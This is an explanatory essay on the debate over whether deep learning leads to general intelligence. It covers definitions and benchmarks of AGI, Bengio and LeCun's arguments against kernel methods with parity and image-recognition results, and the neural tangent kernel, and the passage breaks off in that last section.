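# Why machine-learning researchers disagree about whether deep learning leads to general intelligence

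## What exactly do machine-learning researchers disagree about?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Most of its best-known results since the early 2010s, from image recognition to chatbots, come from deep learning, which uses models with many layers of adjustable units. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have argued for two decades about how deep learning relates to AGI. Some expect that scaling up deep learning will produce AGI. Others expect deep learning to supply only part of such a machine, and still others think it is a mistake to compare statistical tools with minds.

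In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, who works on the theory of machine learning at New York University, said that current systems already pass a common-sense notion of AGI. Yann LeCun, a professor there and a pioneer of deep learning, replied that the G in AGI is nonsense. LeCun had said much the same on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called him "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported.

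A person could accept both Wilson's claim and LeCun's. Wilson claimed that the systems have general intelligence in the ordinary sense of the words, while LeCun claimed that the ordinary concept is muddled.

Something similar happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Outside experts had not fully reviewed the proof, but an MIT researcher said he had verified the computer-checkable version on his own machine, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Elon Musk took the news to mean that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since no car can yet drive itself everywhere and most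 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, the mathematician Nestor Guillen said Alpöge's account showed AI working "more like a tool".

### Learning a function from examples

Researchers on all sides agree on how the basic machinery works. A function takes an input, such as the floor area of a flat, and returns an output, such as its monthly rent. Learning a function from examples means starting with inputs paired with the right answers and adjusting a formula until its outputs come close to those answers.

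Suppose the examples are three flats, of 40, 60 and 100 square metres, at €800, €1,100 and €1,700. A program could simply store the three pairs and repeat them. Its error on those flats would be zero, and it would have nothing to offer for a flat of 50 square metres. What matters is the error on flats that the program has not seen, and researchers call success there generalisation. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, write the difference in the standard notation. For a predictor h, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong an answer is, the error on m training examples is

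L̂(h) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

while the true error is the average over every pair that the source of the data could produce:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

A learner can measure only L̂, so training relies on L being close to it. The usual mathematical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Rents from another country would break that assumption. Correct performance on inputs that differ in kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and much of the dispute is about how much of it current systems have.

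A kernel method predicts the rent of the new flat by comparing it with the stored flats. A similarity function, called the kernel, gives a number near 1 for flats of nearly equal size and near 0 for flats of very different size. The prediction is a weighted sum of the stored rents in which the most similar flats count most. With the kernel exp(−(difference in size/20)²), the 50-square-metre flat has a similarity of 0.78 to each of the two smaller flats and 0.002 to the large one. Dividing each similarity by the sum of the similarities gives the weights, and the predicted rent is about €951. More elaborate kernel methods have more sophisticated ways of fitting the weights to the data, but a person still chooses the kernel beforehand and so decides what counts as similar.

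Choosing a kernel is harder for photographs than for floor area. Shifting a picture of a kitchen by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel, so a kernel that compares pictures pixel by pixel will treat two pictures of the same room as unlike. A deep network passes the picture through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in every layer a little at a time to reduce the error. In networks that recognise images, early layers typically come to respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes, although nobody specified these features. In this process, called feature learning, the network learns its internal description of the input from data, whereas a fixed kernel has that description set in advance.

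A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a deep network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After "The flat is on the third", a good model gives "floor" most of the probability. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to choose a word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

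### Three questions that run together

Researchers disagree about three separate questions: whether deep-learning methods are statistical, which concerns how they work; whether they are enough for AGI, which concerns how far they can go; and whether AGI is a sensible goal, which concerns the concept itself and where researchers should put their effort. People often go from an answer to one of these questions to an answer to another without arguing for the step.

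Three positions recur in this debate. On the sufficiency view, current learning methods will reach general intelligence if developers enlarge them and train them further. On the component view, deep learning will be one part of a generally intelligent system that also needs something nobody has yet invented or added. On the tool view, learning methods are statistical tools for particular tasks, and general intelligence is the wrong description of them or the wrong aim. These positions answer different questions, so they do not form a single scale from enthusiasm to scepticism, and they are not entirely mutually exclusive.

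Hardly any researchers deny that an LLM is statistical, in the sense that it fits probabilities to text, but they disagree about whether such a model can have general intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts the description and still thinks that "we got AGI when we started to have language", as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that predicting the next word is an unusual task, because doing it well requires a model to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that once a model has language, people can ask it an open-ended range of things. Roitblat (2025) starts from nearly the same description and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that the models cannot have the autonomy AGI requires because they treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language. People pose the problem, design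 the architecture and supply the data, which leaves only simple computations for the model. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

Calling deep learning "only statistics" does not by itself show that it will never lead to AGI. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Roitblat's claim that pattern learning cannot lead to autonomy, which Agüera y Arcas would dispute. Neither argument is conclusive. In people, general ability can survive the loss of language: Musser notes that patients who lose the use of words through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation. That may well be true, but it shows only that their abilities are linked, not how wide a range of abilities they have. Roitblat describes a division of labour between people and machines that could change, and researchers can measure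 from year to year how much of a problem people must set up before a machine can take over.

LeCun's position belongs with the component view. In a July 2026 BBC interview, which DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”* relays, he granted that LLMs are very good at programming, mathematics and writing, but said that they handle only well-defined, predictable problems and are no path to human-level or even animal-level intelligence. In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said he wants systems that have lasting memory, can plan, and learn world models from sensory input. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. JEPA, the system his company is building, is still a deep network that learns its internal descriptions from data. Reports of the dispute regularly confuse his rejection of LLMs as the road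 to human-level AI with a rejection of deep learning.

The component view and the sufficiency view are also harder to separate than they look. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. His remark is compatible with either view, since the missing ability might require a new idea or just more of the training that labs already do. And because LLMs can now use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses, someone who counts those programs as added components could say that the component view has already proved correct.

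Andrew Ng gave a mild version of the tool view in *AGI Progress Report*, an undated letter on the website of his education company, DeepLearning.AI. He thought AGI might take 50 or 100 years, doubted that benchmarking machines against humans and animals was the most useful thing to do, and preferred to work on applications of the technology. This advice about priorities does not imply that AGI is impossible or that the idea makes no sense.

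*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) makes that stronger claim about the idea itself. The researchers argue that human intelligence is not general, because evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who is superb by human standards but plays poorly compared with a program that is not hard to write. Hassabis and Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain, like a computer, is general because it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction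 of all possible problems.

Both halves of that exchange seem right, which suggests that the disagreement is over what "general" should mean. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best on every problem. This counts against a literally universal intelligence but not against a machine with the breadth of a person, because the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are patternless noise that nobody will ever need to solve. The problems people do care about share a lot of structure, so one method can be good at very many of them. In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose a system that could learn to beat people at every important task people perform and could also do useful work that people can't. This is, if anything, a higher bar than AGI as most people use the term.

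### What would count as success

If the word can mean so many things, the practical matter is what each meaning would accept as a pass. Dhar and colleagues define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks. The formula leaves Q and the scoring method open. One can think of a definition of AGI as a choice of tasks, scoring method and pass mark.

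*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests machines on the tasks that psychologists use to test people. It defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper derives ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard theory of human cognition based on a century of statistical work on test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a machine that scores 100 counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025.

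| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model passes, and the most informative results are their zeros for memory storage, which is tested with tasks such as recalling the name of someone met the day before. A system with a zero there and full marks on everything else would score only 90. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and different weights would change the score of 57. They also deliberately leave out physical skill and economically valuable know-how, so a machine could in principle score 100 and still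 be unable to make a cup of coffee or hold a job. Their scores are from October 2025 and don't directly measure GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something else, a correlation in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 19 models as test-takers and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores on five benchmarks, against 40 to 60% in people. By that standard LLMs already have more general intelligence than humans, though the fact that later models beat earlier ones at everything is enough to produce a strong correlation. On a similar set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% for models from late 2024 onwards, but Krakauer had only four such models.

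One can also score a system by how efficiently it learns new skills, regardless of what it can already do. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzle tests, proposed this measure in 2019, and LeCun appeals to the same idea when he complains that cars need billions of hours of data. One person who answered LeCun online pointed out that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but there is no agreed way to quantify a person's childhood experience. Among current systems, Astra comes closest on the test built for this purpose, ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the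 model's reasoning between steps. That is some evidence against Roitblat's claim that people do most of the work for the model. The testers themselves caution that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about timelines, uses a stricter definition that covers every task and also requires the machine to be cheaper. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI after the release of Astra that "for me personally, I do think we're there", but AGI Society notes that he named no definition or test. OpenAI's reported results for Astra on work-like tasks include 72.6% on OSWorld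 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are evidence against Astra outperforming people at most paid work, but they don't disprove it, because they don't measure how much of the economy's work it can do. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because checking it would require benchmarking against a set of tasks that never stops growing.

A looser standard makes it easier to conclude that AI already has general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an essay which argues that no single test is decisive, that the evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much less evidence. Wilson's common-sense notion of general intelligence seems close to this.

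Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about how to build a machine that meets it. Hendrycks's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised the field's reliance on it for years. Both could endorse the same ten abilities because the list covers only what a machine must be able to do, not how to build it. The definition doesn't settle whether further training could raise an LLM's score for long-term memory above zero, or whether somebody must first invent a way for networks to go on learning after training ends.

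## Why did deep learning's founders argue that kernel methods could not lead to AI?

In the mid-2000s, LeCun and Bengio had much the same argument with their field about kernel methods, which were then the usual choice for a flexible learning algorithm. They thought kernel methods were useful, but argued that no amount of work on them would lead to AI, and that deep networks might.

The most popular kernel method was the support vector machine (SVM), which sorts inputs into classes. It makes its prediction for a new input x with this formula:

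f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the stored training examples x₁ to xₙ. K is the kernel, so K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new input and example number i. Training sets the weight αᵢ, which determines how much that example counts and in which direction, and the constant b, which is the same for every input. To choose between two classes, the SVM gives one answer when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. A typical kernel is the Gaussian,

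K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²)

where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between two inputs and the width σ controls how quickly similarity fades as the distance grows.

Researchers had good reasons to like SVMs. Training one is a convex problem, which means that the error, pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, has a single valley, and any algorithm that keeps going downhill will find the bottom. Theorists could also prove bounds on how far the true error might exceed the error on the training examples. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, noted that kernel methods had become popular over about ten years, and that their stronger mathematical slant had attracted statisticians and mathematicians who were less interested in neural networks. They also explained why such a simple formula can draw complicated boundaries. Every kernel of this type corresponds to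 a list of features of the input, often an enormous one, and the formula is a weighted sum of those features, which the computer never has to calculate individually. The features stay fixed during training, which adjusts only their weights.

Deep networks had neither advantage. Their error landscape has many valleys, and training could end in a bad one. Bengio (2007) recalled in his summer-school lectures, *Deep Architectures for Baby AI*, that until 2006 nobody knew how to make a deep network do better than one with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The exception was the convolutional network, a design for images that LeCun had worked on since the late 1980s and that companies already used to read bank cheques. Each detector in the network is applied to one small patch of the image at a time, at every position. Further layers average the results over nearby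 positions, so that a feature's exact position matters less.

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues found a way to train another kind of deep network, one layer at a time. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below it, and this gave ordinary training a good starting point. Interest revived slowly. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Bengio and Hinton as saying that most of the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012.

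### The tasks that AI has to learn

Bengio and LeCun (2007) set out the full case in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, a chapter for a book about kernel methods. They began from the no-free-lunch theorem, which means that a researcher has to decide which functions a method should favour. They chose the "AI-set", all the tasks that an intelligent agent should be able to learn, such as seeing, hearing, planning, controlling a body and understanding language. They took this set to be a tiny part of all possible functions, and said that even the human brain is very limited in what it can learn. LeCun's recent complaint about the G in AGI therefore dates back at least to this chapter.

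Bengio and LeCun argued that a machine might not need a great deal of built-in knowledge to find the AI-set, even if the set is small. They used the optic nerve as an example. If every way of connecting its fibres to the brain's visual areas were equally likely, the genome would not have enough bits to specify the right wiring, and no animal would live long enough to learn it. But a good wiring is easy to describe, because it only has to keep neighbouring points of the retina next to each other, and simple chemical gradients can bring that about. They suggested that useful assumptions about the world tend to be short because the brain is part of the same physical world that it has to model. This is a reason for hope about vision, but a weaker one for reasoning or language, where nobody had an equally short assumption to offer.

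They then sorted AI research into three strategies. "Defeatism" means giving up on the AI-set as a whole and designing a representation by hand for each task, so that a standard method such as an SVM can learn it. "Denial" means insisting that no other method is needed, because a Gaussian kernel can already approximate any function and bounds guarantee generalisation. "Optimism", their own strategy, means looking for methods that cover as much of the AI-set as possible with as little hand-made knowledge per task as possible.

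Their answer to "denial", the view that kernel methods are enough because they can approximate any function, is convincing. A proof that these methods can do so doesn't establish how many examples or how much computation they will need, and they could need more examples than anyone could ever collect.

Defeatism is harder to dismiss, and they admitted that it often gets quick results from small amounts of labelled data. They complained that it takes a lot of human labour, since a new type of text or category of object would require new engineering. (Roitblat now makes a similar complaint about LLMs.) They also complained that somebody would have to combine the separately built modules into one coherent system, and would need another learning method to do so. A system of parts does need something to join them, but it doesn't follow that a single method has to learn all the parts as well. In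 his 2009 talk *Future Challenges*, LeCun still listed as an open question whether one learning algorithm with a little built-in structure could produce an intelligent agent, or whether engineers would have to accumulate a large repertoire of modules. Supporters of the sufficiency view and the component view answer it differently today.

### Depth and breadth

The chapter's first technical argument was about depth. A kernel method has only two layers, one that compares the input with the stored examples and one that adds up the results. Two layers can represent any function, but they may need to be extremely wide to do so.

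The standard example is parity, the task of working out whether a string of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd number of 1s. An XOR gate does this for two bits by outputting 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For 32 bits, a first layer of 16 XOR gates can combine the bits in pairs, a second layer of 8 can combine the outputs of the first in pairs, and further layers of 4, 2 and 1 can do the same. That makes 31 gates in 5 layers.

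Now suppose a designer may use only two layers. Each term in the first layer checks for a pattern, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and the second layer outputs "odd" if any term matches. Each term has to check all 32 bits, because flipping any one bit turns an odd string into an even one, and a term that ignored a bit would accept both. Each term therefore matches only one string, so the formula has to list every odd string separately. Half of the 2³² possible strings are odd, so it needs 2³¹ terms, or about 2.1 billion.

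The same problem arises in computer hardware. Bengio and LeCun point out that a circuit for adding two numbers passes the carry from one pair of digits to the next, which takes many steps but few parts. A two-layer circuit for addition would be more or less a lookup table, and in 2006 the largest such table that fitted on one chip had about 32 input bits.

Parity is less of a problem for shallow neural networks than this makes it sound. The number of units a shallow design needs depends on what each unit can do, and a unit in a neural network can add up many inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Bengio and LeCun themselves describe a circuit that solves parity for N bits with N such units in one layer and a single unit on top, which comes to 33 units for 32 bits.

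In 1987, Johan Håstad proved a much more general result for circuits made of ordinary logic gates. For every depth k, some functions need only a modest number of gates at depth k + 1 but an exponential number at depth k. The chapter goes on to claim that *most* functions with a compact deep form would need a very large shallow one, which is plausible but stronger than the theorem. Neither the theorem nor this claim establishes that recognising a face or understanding a sentence is such a function.

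Bengio and LeCun used the way people learn to connect the mathematics to intelligence. People master simple concepts first and build abstract ones out of them, which suggests that abstract concepts have a layered structure. If they didn't, a person could learn new concepts in any order. In his 2009 talk, LeCun used this to argue against convex training. With only one valley, a learner ends up at the same place no matter what it studies first, so he concluded that intelligence can't be a matter of convex optimisation. In *On the Challenge of Learning Abstractions*, Bengio used the same observation to suggest that a well-chosen order of examples, like a school curriculum, might help a deep network avoid bad valleys.

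LeCun's version of the argument seems hasty. The order of lessons could matter simply because nobody has time to study until their error is as low as possible. The fact that order matters fits the idea that people build concepts in layers, but it is far from proof.

### Learning from near neighbours

The second technical argument was against local kernels, which give two inputs a similarity close to zero unless they are near each other. The Gaussian kernel is the main example.

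In the rent example, each of the three flats costs €200 plus €15 per square metre, so a flat of 300 square metres should cost €4,700. The example's Gaussian kernel gives this larger flat a similarity of practically zero to all three, so every term in the sum is practically zero and only b is left. If b is the average rent, the prediction is €1,200, which is less than the €1,700 for a flat a third of the size.

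That case involves inputs far outside the training data, where most methods have trouble. Local kernels can also be inefficient within the range of the data if the right answer changes often. By a theorem that Bengio and LeCun take from Michael Schmitt, a sum of k Gaussians of the same width along a line can cross zero at most 2k times. So if a straight line through the space of inputs crosses the boundary between two classes 19 times, the kernel method needs at least 10 Gaussians, each centered on a training example. Even if the boundary's waves are so regular that one short formula describes them all, the kernel method still has to fit each wave separately. Widening the Gaussians doesn't help, because the boundary then becomes nearly straight and misses the waves.

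Images show how often the answer can change. As a picture of the letter W slides sideways, a fixed pixel level with its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with another U a few pixels away. The problem grows when a picture contains several parts that move independently. If two small shapes can each appear in 1,000 places, an SVM needs a template for each of the million combinations, whereas a network with local detectors can detect each shape separately with only 2,000 checks.

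The chapter's strongest result is again about parity. Suppose all the Gaussians have the same width and each is centred on a string of d bits. Then any function of the form f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) that solves parity must have at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ nonzero weights. For 32 bits, that means at least 2³¹ training examples, half of all possible strings. A local kernel is poorly suited to this problem because the strings most similar to a given string differ from it in one bit, so they all have the opposite parity.

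Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that this theorem has limits. A learner that can put its Gaussians anywhere, instead of only on training examples, can solve parity with d + 1 of them, or 33 for 32 bits. This model is still shallow, and it can solve parity because training can adjust its first layer, so the theorem supports feature learning more directly than it supports depth. The chapter also mentions that a network with one hidden layer becomes a kernel method when that layer is infinitely wide, so the distinction between kernel methods and neural networks is less sharp than it looks.

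Statisticians have an older result of the same kind, called the curse of dimensionality. For a broad class of local methods, if n examples are enough to reach a given error when the input is a single number, then reaching it with d numbers takes about n^((4+d)/5) examples. With n = 100 and d = 16, that comes to 100 million. But Bengio and LeCun noted that having many dimensions doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A smooth function of many inputs can be easy to learn, and data with many dimensions often lie close to a surface with only a few. Local kernels can't handle functions that vary a lot, and experiments are needed to find out whether vision involves such functions.

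### Digits and toys

The two approaches had similar error rates on handwritten digits. The MNIST dataset has 60,000 small images of digits for training and 10,000 for testing. In the figures Bengio and LeCun collected, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel got 1.4% of the test images wrong, slightly better than a neural network with one hidden layer (1.6%). Convolutional networks got between 0.6% and 0.8% wrong. When researchers added distorted copies of the digits to the training set, the best SVM in the chapter's table got 0.67% wrong and the best convolutional network 0.39%.

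The chapter left out results that used straightened digits, but LeCun's 2006 talk *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition* included one, an SVM with an error rate of 0.56%. It misclassified 17 more of the 10,000 test images than the best network did. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, which suits a method that compares whole images.

LeCun's group built a harder dataset, NORB, from photographs of 50 toys in five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars). They took greyscale stereo pairs of each toy from 162 angles under 6 kinds of lighting. They used 25 toys for training and the other 25 for testing, so a network could not succeed by remembering particular toys. One version shows each toy centred on a plain background. In the other, called jittered-cluttered, the toys vary in position, size, tilt, brightness and contrast, and appear against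 cluttered backgrounds with other toys around the edges. This version has 291,600 pairs for training and 58,320 for testing, and a sixth category for images with no toy in the middle.

The researchers trained a convolutional network and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels. They also built a hybrid by training a convolutional network, removing its last layer, and training an SVM on the 100 outputs of the layer before it. In the plain convolutional network, that layer had 80 outputs.

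| Error on test images | SVM | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORB, plain background | 11.6% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| NORB, jittered-cluttered | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

On the jittered-cluttered images, the network made a sixth as many errors as the SVM. Its error rate was 16.4% after just one pass through the training data, which took about a twenty-fifth of the SVM's computing time. Most of the pixels in these images belong to the background, so an SVM comparing two images is mostly comparing clutter. In his 2006 talk, LeCun called kernel machines "glorified template matchers", wrote "OUCH!" next to the result, and added that the convex loss and the error bounds did not seem to help.

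The experiment did not isolate the effect of depth, because the convolutional network also has some knowledge of images built into it, namely that nearby pixels belong together and that a shape stays the same wherever it appears. The Gaussian SVM has no such knowledge, and would do exactly as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The SVM also didn't get the hand-designed features that computer vision specialists would have used. Bengio and LeCun did report one comparison on MNIST in which neither model had built-in knowledge of images. A deep network trained by Hinton's method had an error rate of 0.95%, against 1.4% for the SVM. This is some evidence that depth itself helps, although the effect is much smaller.

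Bengio's 2007 lectures compared SVMs with deep networks on eight artificial tasks, and the results were more mixed. The SVM was slightly better on ordinary digits (2.2% error against 2.4% for the best deep network) and on rotated ones (10.5% against 11.6%). On digits with random noise in the background, it did much worse, at 14.1% against 5.9%. When the background was a picture, a network with three hidden layers beat the SVM, 17.5% to 22.5%, but a network with one hidden layer did better than both, at 16.4%. These results support the claim that a Gaussian kernel can't ignore irrelevant pixels, but they give much less clear evidence about how many layers a network should have.

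The hybrid is probably the most interesting result for the later dispute about components. The same kind of SVM that failed on raw pixels did better than the full network when given the network's learned features. Bengio and LeCun concluded that kernel methods have a place in AI and described the combination as a way of learning the kernel instead of choosing it. But nearly all of the improvement came from the features. Replacing the SVM with a network cut the error by 36 percentage points, and adding an SVM on top of the network cut it by another 1.3. On the plain images, adding the SVM made hardly any difference.

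This supports a modest version of the component idea, since a standard statistical tool can be a useful part of a larger system even if it could never do the whole job. It doesn't support the claim that deep networks lack an ability that another kind of component must supply, because the SVM took over a job that the network's last layer was already doing quite well.

### The case for kernels, and the 2012 ImageNet result

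A defender of kernel methods had three reasonable replies. The first was that guarantees matter. Bengio admitted in 2007 that researchers still did not know why depth worked in convolutional networks but caused so much trouble in other networks, so it is easy to see why people would prefer a method they understood. LeCun's mockery of the bounds was a bit unfair, because the bounds limit the gap between training error and true error and do not guarantee that the true error is small. Still, such a guarantee is little help to someone who needs a machine that can see.

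The second reply was that nobody has to use a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that the theorems about local kernels don't cover a kernel that an expert has designed for the task. But they objected that designing one takes a lot of work and may be of no use for the next task. They said that even for digits, almost 50 years of research had not produced a really good similarity measure.

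The third was that many problems come with little data. Bengio and LeCun conceded that hand-designed features need fewer labelled examples. But kernel methods scale badly to large datasets, because with most training algorithms of the time, doubling the number of examples at least quadrupled the work.

For several years, supporters of kernel methods could also point to results. In 2010 a group of researchers started an annual competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the first winners combined hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures with an SVM, and handled so many pictures by using a stochastic version that learns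 from a few examples at a time. Bengio and LeCun had called this reliance on hand-designed descriptions defeatism. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* notes that nobody entered a deep network in either year.

In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional network called AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. It worked from the raw colour values of the pixels and had 60 million adjustable parameters, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest. The network that LeCun described in his 2006 talk on NORB had about 91,000 parameters. The organisers called 2012 a turning point, and the vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional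 networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

AlexNet's results on ImageNet persuaded the field when theorems and toy problems had not. The SVMs it outperformed used features that specialists had spent years designing, so nobody could object that the kernel methods had been given raw pixels. But the results didn't show how much of the improvement came from depth, because AlexNet also benefited from graphics processors, a very large set of labelled pictures, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to make the network more robust.

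LeCun and Bengio were also partly wrong about what was missing. In 2007 they thought the promising way to make deep networks work was to train them layer by layer without labels, and in 2009 LeCun said that ordinary training alone could not handle more than a few layers. The Toronto team skipped the unlabelled stage and trained AlexNet on labelled pictures in the ordinary way, with more data and more computing power. A researcher can be right that a method can be improved and still be wrong about what it needs, and the same may be true of people who now say what LLMs are missing.

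Deep learning's founders argued that kernel methods could not lead to AI, but they did not claim at the time that deep learning would be enough. The mathematics showed that methods with a fixed local kernel need an impractical number of examples to learn functions that vary a lot, and the experiments gave good evidence that recognising objects is one of those functions. Bengio wrote only that depth "seems a necessary condition for statistical efficiency", and a necessary condition for learning efficiently may be far from sufficient for intelligence. LeCun said in 2009 that kernel methods were "very useful, but they won't take us there", meaning to the intelligence of a rat. He thought the field would need reasoning, planning and models of the world to get there, as well as deep networks. He now similarly says that LLMs are useful but will not be enough.

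## Are deep networks themselves a kind of kernel method?

LeCun dismissed kernel machines as template matchers, and the NORB results gave him some reason to. Since 2018, theorists have proved that deep networks are themselves kernel machines, in certain senses of the term. LeCun's criticism may therefore apply to the networks he was defending. If it does, it also applies to LLMs, which would answer a new question by comparing it with stored text and blending the stored answers. Whether the criticism applies depends on how "kernel" is defined in the theorems.

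### How a network can turn into a kernel machine

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x. The gradient ∇f(x; w) is a list with one number for each weight, which gives how fast the output on x would change if that weight went up slightly. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δw, the new output is approximately

f(x; w + Δw) ≈ f(x; w) + ∇f(x; w) · Δw

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This step is called linearising the network, because it replaces a complicated curve with a straight line that touches it at the current weights.

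Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error and a step size η, the move is

Δw = −η Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w)

Substituting this into the first formula gives the effect of one step on the output for any new input x:

change in f(x) ≈ −η Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

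Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Two inputs are similar under K if changing the weights would affect the network's outputs on both in much the same way. When the output on a training example is too low, a training step raises it on that example and on every input similar to it under K.

All of this holds for any network, but only for one step at a time, because each step changes the weights and therefore the gradients and the kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays the same if the layers are infinitely wide. Roughly, a very wide layer has so many weights contributing to the output that none of them has to change much, and if the weights hardly change, neither do the gradients. Each unit's behaviour changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes still have a large effect on the output.

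If the kernel stays fixed during training, the training steps together amount to an ordinary kernel method. If the output also starts at zero, the trained network computes f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the coefficients αᵢ make f reproduce the training answers. Training also becomes a convex problem when expressed in terms of the network's outputs instead of its weights. This is in slight tension with LeCun's earlier argument that intelligence could not be a matter of convex optimisation.

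No real network is infinitely wide, but Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the result for finite networks in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. If the network is wide enough relative to the number of examples and a few other quantities, its prediction on a new input after training will very probably be within any chosen margin of the kernel formula's prediction.

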